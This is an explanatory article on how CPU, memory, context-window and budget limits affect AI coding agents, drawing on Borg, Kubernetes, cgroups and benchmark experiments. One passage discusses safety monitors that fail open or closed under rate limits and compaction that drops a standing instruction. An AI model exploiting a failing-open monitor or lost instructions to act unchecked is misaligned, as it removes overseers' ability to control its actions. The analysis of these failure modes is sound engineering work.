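# Compressible and incompressible resources: which limits on AI agents slow them down and which make them fail

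## What makes a resource compressible or incompressible?

Engineers who run large computer clusters divide the resources that programs use into two classes. The system can take back a *compressible* resource, such as processor time, by slowing the program down. It can usually take back an *incompressible* resource, such as memory, only by killing the program. Google engineers were using these terms by 2011. AI agents now run into both kinds of limit, and into a further kind that the terms do not cover.

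An *agent* is a language model run in a loop where it chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results. To fix a bug in a Python library, for example, the model reads the bug report and requests a *tool call*, a single action such as opening a file or running the test suite. The *harness*, the program around the model, executes the call and returns the output. The model then requests another call, and the loop continues until the tests pass or something stops the run. The commands normally run inside a *container*, an isolated environment with its own files and share of the machine's resources. Linux sets that share through *cgroups* (control groups), which measure and limit the resources used by a group of processes. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's documentation of the feature, describes a tree of groups in which no group can override a restriction set higher up.

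The ordinary machine resources this agent uses are CPU time, memory and disk space. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured them over 144 runs of the coding agent Claude Code on software-engineering tasks, with no limits set. CPU use averaged less than 14% of a single core. Memory stayed near 185 MB for much of a run and jumped when a tool call started a heavy process. In the most extreme run, on a medical-imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB and averaged 264 MB. The container images took up 2.9 to 17.3 GB of disk space.

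The agent also uses three things that the operating system does not manage. The first is the *context window*, the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once. It is measured in *tokens*, the pieces, often shorter than a word, that a model splits text into. The second is access to the model, which the harness usually gets through a provider's API. The provider sets a *rate limit*, a cap on requests or tokens per unit of time. The third is money, because the provider charges for every request.

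### The definition from Borg

The standard definition comes from *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015), which describes the system that places and supervises work on Google's machines. Compressible resources, such as CPU cycles and disk bandwidth, are "rate-based", and Borg can reclaim them by lowering a task's quality of service. Non-compressible resources, such as memory and disk space, "generally cannot be reclaimed without killing the task".

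Whether a resource is compressible determines what Borg does when a machine runs short of it. If memory or disk space runs out, the supervising program on that machine immediately terminates tasks, lowest priority first, until the reservations of the remaining tasks fit. If CPU runs out, the program *throttles* tasks, which means it delays their use of the processor without ending them, and it favours those that have to answer users quickly. Throttling gets the machine through a short spike without ending any tasks, but it adds no capacity, so if the shortage lasts, Borg's central controller removes tasks from the machine.

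Borg's defaults reflect the difference in risk between CPU and memory. Most tasks can exceed their CPU limit when the machine has spare CPU, and only 5% of the tasks that serve waiting users have this turned off. Using spare memory is off by default because it makes a task more likely to be killed, but 79% of batch tasks have it on because a widely used data-processing framework enables it. Verma and colleagues report that this usually works, though Borg occasionally kills a batch task when a more urgent one needs the memory.

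The word is older than the paper. Tim Hockin of Google used it in *Control Loops In Userspace*, his slides for the 2011 Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of kernel developers. The slides described the problem of overcommitment. Google sold guaranteed resources to important jobs, then lent whatever those jobs left idle to cheaper ones. When an important job's load spiked, the machine had to reclaim the lent resources quickly, and it mattered a great deal whether they were CPU or RAM. Hockin's list of what makes up a container already reflects the later division, with "CPU rate" and "disk bandwidth" alongside "memory space" and "disk space".

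Many of Borg's engineers went on to build Kubernetes, the open-source system that now runs containers in much of the industry, and they kept the same vocabulary. An early design document for Kubernetes gives every resource type a yes-or-no field for compressibility. The system can throttle compressible types "in a relatively benign manner", but throttling any other type "is likely to cause grief". The document classifies disk space, in bytes, as incompressible, but disk access time and operations per second as compressible. Kubernetes treats an unclassified resource as incompressible, which is the cautious default.

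From there the terms spread into manuals and talks. Red Hat's *Compute Resources*, a guide to its Kubernetes product, repeats the split between CPU and memory, and a talk at QCon New York classed the number of processes and the number of inodes (the records that a file system keeps for its files) as incompressible. Kubernetes also applies the distinction in a setting, described in *Reserve Compute Resources for System Daemons*, that enforces only the limits on compressible resources for a machine's own background services. The guide recommends starting with this setting because a mistake is less likely to cause a failure.

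### Why a processor can wait and memory cannot

A program that does not get CPU time now can get it later and still produce the same result, because the kernel has saved its place. A page of memory, by contrast, holds data. If the test suite has loaded a large medical image and the kernel takes away the pages that hold it, the next instruction that reads the image has nothing to read. Heo's documentation calls memory "stateful" and recommends sharing "stateless" resources, such as CPU cycles, by proportional weights.

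Linux can freeze a cgroup, which stops every process in it until someone unfreezes it. This immediately frees the group's whole share of the processor but leaves its data where they are. Freezing a program that holds 4 GB of memory therefore does not in itself free any of it.

The word "generally" in Borg's definition allows for some exceptions. The kernel can drop a cached copy of a file that is still on disk, and it can move idle pages to disk if the machine has swap space. In both cases, the kernel can free the memory only because the contents are stored somewhere else.

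An agent's context window is incompressible in Borg's sense, which is unrelated to data compression. As with memory, each file the agent reads takes up room until something removes it, and slowing the agent doesn't free any. When the window fills, many harnesses perform *compaction*, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary or deletes them. This is compression in the everyday sense, and it lets the agent continue instead of being killed, but it loses information.

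### A third kind: the consumable budget

Limits on money, total tokens and the number of turns fit neither class. Each is a *consumable budget*, a fixed total that the agent uses up. In *Agent Contracts*, a formal scheme for bounding what agents consume, Ye and Tan (2026) give a typical set of budgets: 100,000 tokens, 50 API calls, ten rounds and five dollars. They note that the share of a budget already used can never fall, because consumption is cumulative. Under their scheme, exhausting any one budget ends the contract.

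A limit on a compressible resource caps the rate of use, $u(t) \le R$, averaged over some short period. A limit on an incompressible resource caps the amount held at a given moment, $h(t) \le M$, and $h$ can go down again. A consumable budget caps the total used so far, $C(t) \le B$, and $C$ only goes up.

Borg's two classes depend on how the system can reclaim a resource, but a spent dollar can't be reclaimed, so money belongs in a third class. An agent running at half speed spends the same total on the same work, only later. Killing the agent prevents further spending but recovers nothing, whereas killing a process that uses too much memory frees that memory. Any control on spending therefore has to act before the money is spent. This three-way division is an extension of Borg's scheme proposed here for agents, and is not standard terminology.

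The distinction has a precedent in research on project scheduling. As summarised in *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), this research separates *renewable* resources, whose capacity is restored each period, from *non-renewable* ones, which have a fixed total for the whole project. By that test, CPU and memory are both renewable and a project's money is not. A monthly spending cap falls in between, because it is fixed within each month and resets the next.

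A closer precedent is *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (2021), in which Luo, Pan and colleagues added a "privacy budget" to Kubernetes as a resource alongside CPU and memory. The budget comes from differential privacy, a method that puts a mathematical bound on how much a trained model can reveal about the people in its data. Each model trained on the same data permanently uses up part of the budget. A standard fair-sharing algorithm lost its fairness guarantee because used budget is never returned, so Luo and colleagues designed a new one that releases the budget gradually to leave some for later jobs.

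The three kinds of limit differ in how they count use, so the same resource can be limited in all three ways. A provider's cap on tokens per minute limits a rate, the context window limits how many tokens are held at once, and a cap on total tokens is a consumable budget. CPU time can be limited to a share of the processor or to a fixed number of CPU-seconds. The task sheet in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) combines different kinds of limit by giving the agent one GPU, eight CPU cores, 64 GB of memory, an API budget and a time budget. The harness stops when either budget runs out. The agent can keep all eight cores busy until the end, but it can spend the API budget only once. Because time is limited too, throttling the agent reduces how much it can get done.

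| What the agent uses | What the limit counts | Kind | How the system gets it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU time | share of the processor | compressible | slow the program |
| API requests | requests or tokens per minute | compressible | make the agent wait |
| Memory | bytes held | incompressible | usually, kill the program |
| Disk space | bytes held | incompressible | delete files or kill the task |
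| Context window | tokens held | incompressible | summarise or delete text |
| Money | total spent | consumable budget | it cannot |

### Four things a limit can do

What happens at a limit depends on both the kind of resource and whoever enforces the limit. The enforcer can *delay* the program, *refuse* its request, *discard* something it holds or *kill* it. Linux does all four with memory. When a group of processes exceeds a threshold that an administrator can set, the kernel delays them while it tries to recover memory. It also refuses some requests. Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* gives an example in which a container limited to 80 MB of "huge pages" (memory in unusually large blocks) asks for more and the allocation fails. The kernel also discards cached copies of files. When memory has run out, or a group has exceeded its hard limit, the kernel kills a process,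 which is called an *OOM kill* (for "out of memory").

Whether a resource is compressible can depend on the software. Kubernetes' *Quality-of-Service for Memory Resources* (2021) explains that the first version of cgroups could not throttle memory, so a container that exceeded its limit was killed. The second version added memory throttling, and Kubernetes' *KEP-2570* (2021), which proposes using this feature, reached beta in 2026, with throttling only where operators turn it on. Memory is still not as compressible as CPU, because throttling slows the growth of a program's memory but does not free the data the program still needs. Throttling also requires *headroom*, the gap between the amount of memory a program is guaranteed and the amount at which the system stops it. Where the two are equal, Kubernetes sets no throttling threshold.

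How much damage a response does depends partly on the harness. If an API server refuses a request, a harness that waits and retries only delays the work, but one that treats the error as fatal ends the run. Ye and Tan borrow real-time computing's distinction between *hard* constraints, whose violation causes termination, and *soft* ones, whose violation permits graceful degradation. For an agent, *graceful degradation* means that work continues more slowly or at lower quality, and that the agent's state and rules survive. *Hard failure* means that work stops or the system kills it, possibly with loss of state. Zheng and colleagues compare agents with serverless functions, which are small stateless programs that a platform can just run again after a kill, and note that a killed agent loses all the context it has built up. That holds when the harness dies too and has saved nothing. If only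 the test suite dies, the agent may just read an error message and try something smaller.

The condition about rules in the definition above is easy to miss. If the user begins by telling the agent never to touch the production database and compaction later drops that sentence, the agent keeps working at full speed and may fix the bug, but its degradation is not graceful because it has lost the instruction that mattered most.

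That instruction is a *safeguard*, meaning anything intended to keep an agent within bounds, such as standing instructions, approval steps, content filters, monitors, logs and stop commands. Safeguards use the same resources as the work. An instruction takes up context, a log needs disk space, and a monitor built on a second model needs its own API requests. Suppose the monitor must inspect every command before the harness runs it, but hits its rate limit. The safeguard *fails open* if the harness runs the command anyway and *fails closed* if the harness blocks it. Failing closed means that a shortage of API requests stops the bug fix. The work can continue if the safeguard fails open, but a single unchecked command can do serious harm, since, as *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out, deleting data takes very few tokens.

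## What happens when an agent hits a CPU, bandwidth or time limit?

When an agent's container reaches its CPU limit, Linux only throttles it. The agent can still lose its work, because timeouts and health checks keep running while it waits.

### How Linux enforces a CPU quota

The `cpu.max` setting limits CPU time. Heo documents it as two numbers in microseconds, a quota and a period. A value of "50000 100000" lets a group of processes use 50 ms of CPU time in every 100 ms, an average of half a core. The default, "max 100000", means no limit.

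*CFS Bandwidth Control*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how the kernel enforces a CPU limit. At the start of each period, the kernel refills a pool with the group's full quota. Each core running the group's threads draws time from the pool in slices, 5 ms long by default. Once the pool is empty and a core has used up its slice, the kernel throttles the group's threads on that core until the next period begins.

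The quota counts CPU time on all cores together, so a program with many threads can use it up quickly. If an agent runs a test suite with eight busy threads on eight cores, under a quota of 50 ms of CPU time per 100 ms, the threads together use 8 ms of CPU time every millisecond. They use up the quota in 50/8 = 6.25 ms and then wait for 93.75 ms. This assumes the threads share the quota evenly. With 5 ms slices, six of them would stop after 5 ms and two after 10 ms. A job that needs 400 ms of CPU time would take 50 ms without the limit and just over 700 ms with it.

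Many programs start too many threads because they don't account for their CPU quota. According to *Reducing Tail Latencies Through Environment- and Neighbour-aware Thread Management* (2024), the interfaces that programs use to find out how much CPU they have often omit the quota. A test runner that starts one worker per core could therefore start 64 workers on a 64-core machine, even if its container is only entitled to half a core. *The container throttling problem* (Mackey and Luu, 2019) describes a case at Twitter, where Java's garbage collector, which pauses a program while it frees memory, used to start one thread for every core on the machine. The threads used up the quota so fast that a pause that should have lasted less than a second could last many seconds.

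Operators can shorten the waits by shortening the period. A quota of 5 ms per 10 ms is still half a core, but no wait lasts longer than 10 ms. Mackey and Luu warn that this adds scheduling overhead and may increase total throttling. Linux can also let a group save some unused quota for a later burst, but this increases interference with other programs.

A CPU weight slows a program only when others are competing with it, whereas a quota throttles it even on an otherwise idle machine. The kernel adds up the weights of the groups that are ready to run and divides the processor among them in proportion. Arpaci-Dusseau (2023), in *Benchmarking Linux CGroup and Schedule Idle*, gives the example of three groups with weights of 150, 100 and 50, which get a half, a third and a sixth of the CPU when all of them are busy. If only the last one is busy, it can use the whole processor. Kubernetes turns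 a container's CPU *request* into a weight and its CPU *limit* into a quota.

Weights only partly protect a program from other programs on the same machine. Arpaci-Dusseau ran a server with 16 clients on a 16-core machine, then started a heavy background job. Without weights, the server's slowest responses (the 99.99th percentile) took about 50% longer after the job started. When the server had twice the job's weight, they took 30% longer. Running the job under Linux's idle-priority policy kept the server's response times steadiest, but cut the job's throughput by a factor of 7.5.

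### Disk and network caps

The disk equivalent of `cpu.max` is `io.max`, which caps bytes per second and operations per second, separately for reads and writes. According to Heo's documentation, the kernel delays operations at the limit and allows short bursts. The documentation's example limits reads to about 2 MB per second. At that rate, an agent would need nearly five minutes to read a 600 MB dataset.

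Some disk operations, such as moving memory pages to swap, are unsafe to delay because higher-priority programs may be waiting for them. When Linux throttles one group of processes to protect another group's disk response times, it lets these operations through and counts them against the group that caused them. It then delays that group's processes instead, by up to one second at a time.

Linux caps network bandwidth outside cgroups, in the layer that sends packets. It holds packets in a queue and drops some if the queue overflows. With TCP, the protocol behind most downloads, the sender slows down and retransmits lost packets, so the file arrives complete but late. A 1 GB download at 10 megabits per second takes more than 13 minutes. Operators sometimes want this slowness, for instance to make stealing a model's weights take longer.

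### When a delay becomes a failure

Suppose an agent's test suite needs 120 seconds of CPU time and runs on one core. With the whole core, it finishes in 120 seconds. With half a core, it needs 240 seconds, so if the harness limits each tool call to 180 seconds, the harness kills the suite when three-quarters of the work is done. The agent sees a timeout instead of a test result, even though nothing is wrong with the code or the tests. It may look for an infinite loop that doesn't exist, or run the same suite again and lose another three minutes.

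The harness could check the kernel's throttling statistics, which record how many times a group ran out of quota and how long it waited. If the harness included this information in the error message, the agent could choose a sensible response, such as running only the tests for the file it has changed.

An agent usually works under several deadlines at once. Harbor's *Task Difference*, part of the documentation for a framework that runs agents on benchmark tasks, has an example settings file that allows 120 seconds for the agent, 120 seconds for the program that checks its work and 600 seconds for building the environment. The same file gives the container one CPU. All three timeouts measure elapsed time, but the work needs a certain amount of CPU time, so lowering the CPU setting makes all three deadlines harder to meet.

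Health checks add another deadline. Kubernetes can query a container at regular intervals and restart it if it repeatedly fails to respond in time. A throttled container may be working correctly and still respond too late. Starting up often takes a lot of CPU, so the restarted container may be throttled again, fail the next checks and keep restarting. If the agent's harness runs inside that container and has saved nothing, each restart is a hard failure.

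A CPU shortage can lead to an OOM kill. Shetty, Shwartz and colleagues (2025), in *CPU-Limits kill Performance*, saw this while testing web applications made up of many small services. Throttling caused requests to pile up, and in a few cases the queue pushed a container over its memory limit. The restart reduced capacity, and other containers then hit their own limits or let requests time out.

Mackey and Luu call a similar pattern at Twitter a "throttling death spiral". Requests keep arriving while a server is throttled, so it resumes with more work than before and uses up its next quota sooner. Other programs may then mark the server as dead and send their requests to the remaining servers, which makes those servers more likely to be throttled too. A single agent is less exposed to this because it normally waits for one tool call to finish before requesting the next. A service that many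 agents share, such as a common database or build server, is exposed in the same way as Twitter's servers.

### Should containers have CPU limits at all?

Engineers disagree about this, and the dispute is mostly about quotas. Hardly anyone objects to weights.

Shetty and colleagues argue that services that have to respond quickly should have no CPU limits. When they limited just one of the 19 containers in a hotel-booking application, the slowest responses of the whole application took five times as long, although the limited container used no less CPU than before. Part of the reason is that requests arrive unevenly. If a container may use 30 ms of CPU time per period and each request needs 10 ms, it can handle three requests per period. When four arrive together, the fourth has to wait for the next period even if the processor is idle, and it then delays the requests behind it.

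Their main argument is that a limit makes response times much worse if a program hits it and is unnecessary if the program never does. Setting the limit comfortably high costs money when the request has to rise with it, because the system then reserves capacity that the program rarely uses. In their tests, this took 25–45% more CPU than the containers used. Without limits, the hotel application needed 38% less CPU on average to meet its response-time target.

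Twitter saw the same waste in its largest service, which had a quota of 20 cores but began to miss its response-time target at an average of about eight. Short spikes above 20 cores were exhausting the quota. After engineers reduced the number of threads, the service could handle about twice the load. Uber's *Avoiding CPU Throttling in a Containerized Environment* reports that requests which normally take a few milliseconds could take more than 100 ms.

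*The Case for Kubernetes Resource Limits* (Kubernetes, 2023), a post on the project's blog by an engineer at Grafana Labs, argues for limits because they make performance predictable. Without them, a program's speed depends on how much capacity its neighbours leave unused, and it is hard to find out afterwards how much that was. A service may pass every test on a quiet machine and then slow down when busier programs move in, possibly until requests pile up and the kernel kills it for lack of memory. Before Twitter introduced quotas, it relied on weights alone, without limits, and most teams found it too difficult to estimate how their services would perform under load. Mackey and Luu add that at least one other company had severe incidents after removing its quotas.

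Shetty and colleagues reply that weights already guarantee each container a minimum. Kubernetes doesn't let the CPU requests on a machine add up to more than the machine has, so every container can get what it requested, however busy the other containers are. They demonstrated this with two applications on a four-core machine, where a growing load on one slowed that application down but not the other. The guarantee covers only CPU time, though. Programs on the same machine also compete for cache and memory bandwidth, and Shetty and colleagues accept that a limit on background jobs can help with that.

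Some engineers have tried to avoid the choice. Uber assigned containers to particular cores, so a program with four cores can never run on more than four at once and has no quota to exhaust. Twitter changed its kernel to cap the number of cores a container can use at any moment, which roughly halved the cost of a typical service whose thread counts nobody had tuned.

These measurements come from web services, where a delay of 100 ms matters. An agent's test suite can have thousands of such delays and still finish in time, so the fivefold slowdown that Shetty and colleagues measured doesn't apply directly to agents. Quotas still waste CPU, because agents use little on average but need a lot in short bursts, and a quota stops them from using idle cores during those bursts. Quotas also still make run times more predictable. With weights alone, the same test suite might finish in one minute on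 a quiet machine and time out on a busy one. Weights still seem the better default for ordinary agent work, provided that operators set timeouts based on the guaranteed share of the CPU rather than the speed they usually see. The case for a fixed limit is stronger in a benchmark, where every agent should face the same conditions.

### How Terminal-Bench recalibrated its limits

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that scores agents on command-line tasks, has had to revise its limits repeatedly. In September 2025, an entry that seemed to top its leaderboard turned out to have changed the timeouts. Terminal-Bench (2025) explained that the result could not be compared with the others because an agent may do better with more time.

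Equal limits can still be too tight. *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (Terminal-Bench, 2026) reports that the maintainers reviewed the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and found eight whose resource budgets were too small for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. The problem came back in version 3.0, even though Terminal-Bench told agents how long they had for each task. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by a contributor to the benchmark, says some tasks failed because the budget was too small for the work, not because the agents couldn't do it. A pass rate doesn't distinguish between these causes, so when limits are tight it partly reflects the benchmark's settings.

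In version 4.0, released in August 2026, the maintainers recalibrated the time, CPU and memory limits together. Following a method from an experiment by Anthropic, they first ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected agents to need. They then chose limits low enough to be reasonable but high enough not to affect the scores. They raised the CPU and memory limits and gave every task the same eight-hour agent timeout.

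Terminal-Bench reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, and the leading models now time out rarely or never. The announcement doesn't give the number of timeouts before and after. The release also removed eight tasks and fixed 19 others, so the extra resources may not account for the whole improvement.

Most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model or cases where it exceeded its maximum output length, which more time and CPU can't fix. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was an exception among the newer models because it still sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and also struggled to stay within the output limit. Terminal-Bench (2026) set no time or resource limits for a separate set of projects that take days.

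A shortage of CPU or bandwidth leads to graceful degradation only if every timeout that applies to the work allows for the delay. If the harness stops every tool call after 180 seconds, a test suite that needs 240 seconds on half a core will fail every time, even if the whole run has an eight-hour timeout. For a command that needs $W$ seconds of CPU time and can count on $c$ cores, each timeout must be at least $W/c$ plus the time the command spends waiting for the disk and the network. The timeout for the whole run must also cover all the other commands and the model's response time. An operator who halves an agent's CPU should therefore recheck every timeout, starting with the shortest.

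## What happens when an agent runs out of memory, and can it be slowed instead of killed?

Longer timeouts don't help a test suite that runs out of memory. If it needs 4 GB at once but is limited to 1 GB, Linux usually kills it, unless the system can keep some of its data elsewhere. How much work an agent loses depends on which processes die and what the harness has saved outside the container. Operators can prevent some of these kills by slowing the processes instead, mainly when the shortage is brief.

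### The hard limit and the OOM kill

The `memory.max` setting caps a cgroup's memory, including cached files, network buffers and some of the kernel's own records as well as the programs' data. When a group reaches the cap and the kernel can't free enough memory by dropping cached files or swapping, the kernel kills a process in the group. According to Heo's documentation, it never kills a process outside the group in this case, so an agent that hits its own limit doesn't cause agents in other groups to be killed.

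The program gets no usable warning. When a Python script asks for 2 GB, Linux normally grants the request at once and supplies the physical memory only as the script fills it. The request has already succeeded by the time the group reaches its limit, and the kernel ends the script with a signal that no program can catch. The harness typically receives exit code 137 and perhaps the word "Killed". The kernel records the number of kills in `memory.events` and the highest usage in `memory.peak`. A harness that reads these files can tell the agent that memory was the cause and roughly how much the command needed.

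The kernel normally kills the process that uses the most memory. In a container with a 185 MB harness and a 4 GB test suite, it kills the test suite and the harness survives. An administrator can change this with `memory.oom.group`, which makes the kernel kill every process in a group together, except any the administrator has exempted. This suits programs made of several processes that depend on each other, such as a test runner that would otherwise wait forever for dead workers, but it is bad for an agent if the harness belongs to the same group. Recent versions of Kubernetes turn on group kills for containers by default on machines with cgroups v2, though operators can turn them off.

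A container can also be killed while it is below its own memory limit. If it uses more memory than it requested and the whole machine runs short, Kubernetes will probably evict it.

### Why no single limit fits an agent

Zheng and colleagues measured 144 runs, covering 111 tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. The harness itself used a steady 185 MB or so, and nearly all the variation in memory use came from the commands it ran. Git commands added 13.5 MB on average. Test runs added much more, with a 95th-percentile increase of 518 MB under Haiku and 234 MB under GLM.

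The bursts lasted one or two seconds, and memory could grow by almost 3 GB in one second. Zheng and colleagues took only one reading per second, so the true peaks may have been higher. With Haiku, 98.5% of the readings that showed a burst above 300 MB fell within tool calls. With GLM, the figure was 67.3%, even though tool calls took up only 35.8% of the time.

These bursts make it hard to choose a value for `memory.max`. The medical-imaging run peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB, so a limit at the peak leaves $1 - 264/4060 \approx 93\%$ of the memory idle on average. A limit of 300 MB wastes little memory but kills the test suite the first time it runs. A compromise of 2 GB still kills the test suite and leaves 87% of the memory idle on average.

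Past usage is a poor guide to the right memory limit. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks and was barely correlated with conversation length (below 0.11). Usage could also grow within a run. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, in one case 56 times. Some of these loops left up to 502 MB of memory unreleased, so a limit that is high enough for the first attempt may be too low for a later one.

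Sharing memory between agents reduces the waste, because agents rarely burst at the same moment. Suppose a machine runs 32 agents like the one on the medical-imaging task, each with a baseline of 230 MB and, at any moment, a 2% chance of needing the full 4,060 MB. Reserving peak memory for every agent takes 130 GB, but a shared pool of 23 GB is enough for four to burst at once. If the agents burst independently, five or more bursts coincide about 0.04% of the time. Agents working on copies of the same task could burst together more often. The pool will sometimes run short, and the operator has to decide whether to make an agent wait or kill it.

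### What more headroom did to benchmark scores

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, reports that Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's Kubernetes cluster had treated each task's recommended resources as both the guaranteed amount and the limit at which it killed the container, so a momentary spike in use was enough to end the task. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

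Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources (1×) to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5.8% | – |
| 3× | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Between 1× and 3×, errors fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate did not change significantly (p = 0.40). Anthropic's explanation, based on the runs, is that most of the tasks killed at 1× would have failed anyway, because the agent hit the limit while exploring and was not on the way to a correct solution.

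Above 3×, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points, so most of that gain cannot have come from avoiding errors. The extra resources let agents use methods that were impossible before, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. On a task that involves fitting a Bayesian network, some models began by installing the standard Python data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container ran out of memory during the installation, before the agent had written any of its solution. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

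Terminal-Bench's recommendations cover both CPU and memory, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory. In a smaller experiment on the benchmark SWE-bench, Anthropic varied only the RAM, over 227 problems with ten attempts each. The success rate was 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the baseline RAM than with the baseline. SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources than Terminal-Bench tasks, so a smaller effect is plausible.

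Anthropic recommends that benchmarks give each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which it is killed. It suggests setting the limit so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended resources met that criterion. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the configurations match.

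For people who use agents rather than score them, the results suggest that the number of OOM kills overstates the number of lost solutions, at least on tasks like these. A tight limit can still prevent solutions by ruling out the method an agent would have chosen. If another method needs less memory, the agent can switch to it only if it survives the kill and learns what caused it.

### Does a kill destroy everything the agent knows?

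Zheng and colleagues argue that killing and restarting works badly for agents. Starting the container and the harness took 31–48% of total task time in their runs, and a restarted agent may not reach the same solution. Three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced entirely different code changes.

They also claim that the context lost in a kill "cannot be checkpointed or migrated". That fits the setup they measured, in which Claude Code ran inside each container, but it isn't true of agents in general. A language model normally keeps no memory between requests, so the harness sends it the conversation so far each time. Most of the agent's information about its task is therefore in that transcript. A harness can save the transcript to a file or database on another machine, where it survives if the harness is killed.

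*Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic first put its hosted agents' harness, transcript and working files in a single container, so the session was lost if the container failed. Anthropic then moved the harness and the transcript out. Now, when a container fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can ask for a new container and try again. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the transcript and continues from the last recorded event.

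The conversation is only part of an agent's state. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes between the harness's own state (the conversation, approvals and the agent's position in the work), the saved connection to an existing container, and a snapshot of the working files. Each restores something different. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* adds that an agent with externally stored state can continue in a fresh container from its last checkpoint. The agent loses any changes it made to its files after that checkpoint.

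| Where the harness runs | What the kernel kills | Is the transcript saved outside? | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the container | the test suite only | yes or no | the result of that command |
| in the container | every process | no | the whole run, if the container's disk goes too |
| in the container | every process | yes | the result, and files not saved elsewhere |
| outside the container | every process in the container | yes or no | the result, and files not saved elsewhere |

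Restoring only some of the state can cause new errors. Suppose the agent has fixed a bug, the kernel kills the container, and the new container starts from a snapshot taken before the fix. The transcript still contains the edit, so the agent may go on to the next step with the bug back in the code. A harness can avoid this by telling the agent which snapshot the container started from. A resumed agent may also repeat actions outside the container. For example, if the harness crashes after sending an email but before recording it, the agent may send the email again.

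Not all commercial agents can recover from running out of memory or report it clearly. In *Cloud Agent unclear error and termination of sessions*, a bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user asked a cloud agent to load more financial data than its 16 GB of RAM could hold. The agent reported only that its container had "failed to start: terminated", and the session could not continue. Cursor's support staff confirmed the fault and suggested reading the data in chunks. The agent could have done that itself if its session had survived and the error had mentioned memory.

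### Throttling memory, and the livelock problem

When a group of processes exceeds its `memory.high` threshold, Linux slows the processes down, with longer delays the further the group is over. Exceeding this threshold never triggers an OOM kill, and in extreme conditions the group's memory use can keep growing. Heo's documentation recommends `memory.high` when an outside process monitors the group and can either grant more memory or end the program.

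The delay helps only if memory becomes free while the program waits. It works well if another agent's burst is about to end, or if the group holds cached files that the kernel can drop. If one test suite needs 4 GB for itself and can have only 3 GB, waiting will not free enough memory.

Kubernetes proposed memory throttling in KEP-2570, but tests in 2023 showed that a program which allocated memory quickly could get stuck at `memory.high` indefinitely. The kernel freed some memory, the program used it at once, and the kernel had to start again. This is a *livelock*, in which a system stays busy but makes no progress. The throttling also kept the program from reaching `memory.max`, where a clean OOM kill would have ended it. Kubernetes cancelled the planned beta release.

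The proposal now attributes the livelock to Linux kernels older than version 5.9, which came out in October 2020, and says that newer kernels guarantee progress. Version 1.37 of Kubernetes, which Kubernetes (2026) announced in August, turns the feature on by default but sets no `memory.high` value until the operator chooses a throttling factor $f$. For a container that requests $r$ bytes and has a limit of $L$, throttling then begins at

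$$H = r + f\,(L - r)$$

With $f = 0.9$, a request of 1 GB and a limit of 4 GB, throttling starts at 3.7 GB.

A burst that grows by 3 GB per second would cross the 0.3 GB between those thresholds in a tenth of a second. Zheng and colleagues point out that monitoring programs outside the kernel take tens of milliseconds to react, so without the kernel's delays a monitor would barely have time to intervene. Even with the newer kernels, a program that needs more memory than it can have will slow down a great deal before it dies, and the harness will see only a command that has stopped producing output. A timeout may then end the command first, which could mislead the agent just as it could under a CPU limit, unless the harness checks the throttling count in `memory.events`.

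Guaranteeing memory to a container can backfire too. *Tiered Memory Protection with Memory QoS* (Kubernetes, 2026) describes an optional policy for containers whose memory request equals their limit, under which the kernel never takes back the requested memory. According to KEP-2570, this protection extends to cached files. When such a container fills up, the kernel cannot drop the cache to make room, so it kills a process instead. An agent that reads a large code repository could have its test run killed this way even though much of its memory held only copies of files on disk.

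### Moving data out of memory, or giving it up

If the medical-imaging suite can keep only 1 GB in memory, the kernel can swap about 3 GB out to disk. At 1 GB per second, this takes around three seconds, and reading the data back takes another three. This delay is acceptable if the suite goes through the data once, in order. If it keeps jumping between images, it has to wait for the disk repeatedly, and each wait can take about a thousand times as long as reading from memory. Swap therefore makes memory compressible by using disk bandwidth, which is also compressible.

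Swap can run out as well. The Linux setting `memory.swap.high` marks the point at which a group has used so much swap that it is unlikely to recover. Beyond that point, the kernel delays all the group's further allocations so that another program can carry out its own out-of-memory procedure. For an agent, that program could save the transcript and the changed files, end the test suite and tell the agent why.

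Freezing an agent stops its memory use from growing while another agent finishes. Checkpointing also frees the memory the agent already holds, by writing the state of its running processes to disk so that the system can stop them and resume them later. Kubernetes 1.37 includes an early (alpha) version of this for whole groups of containers, if the software running the containers supports it. A checkpointed agent loses time but keeps its state, so it is a better candidate for eviction than one that would have to start again.

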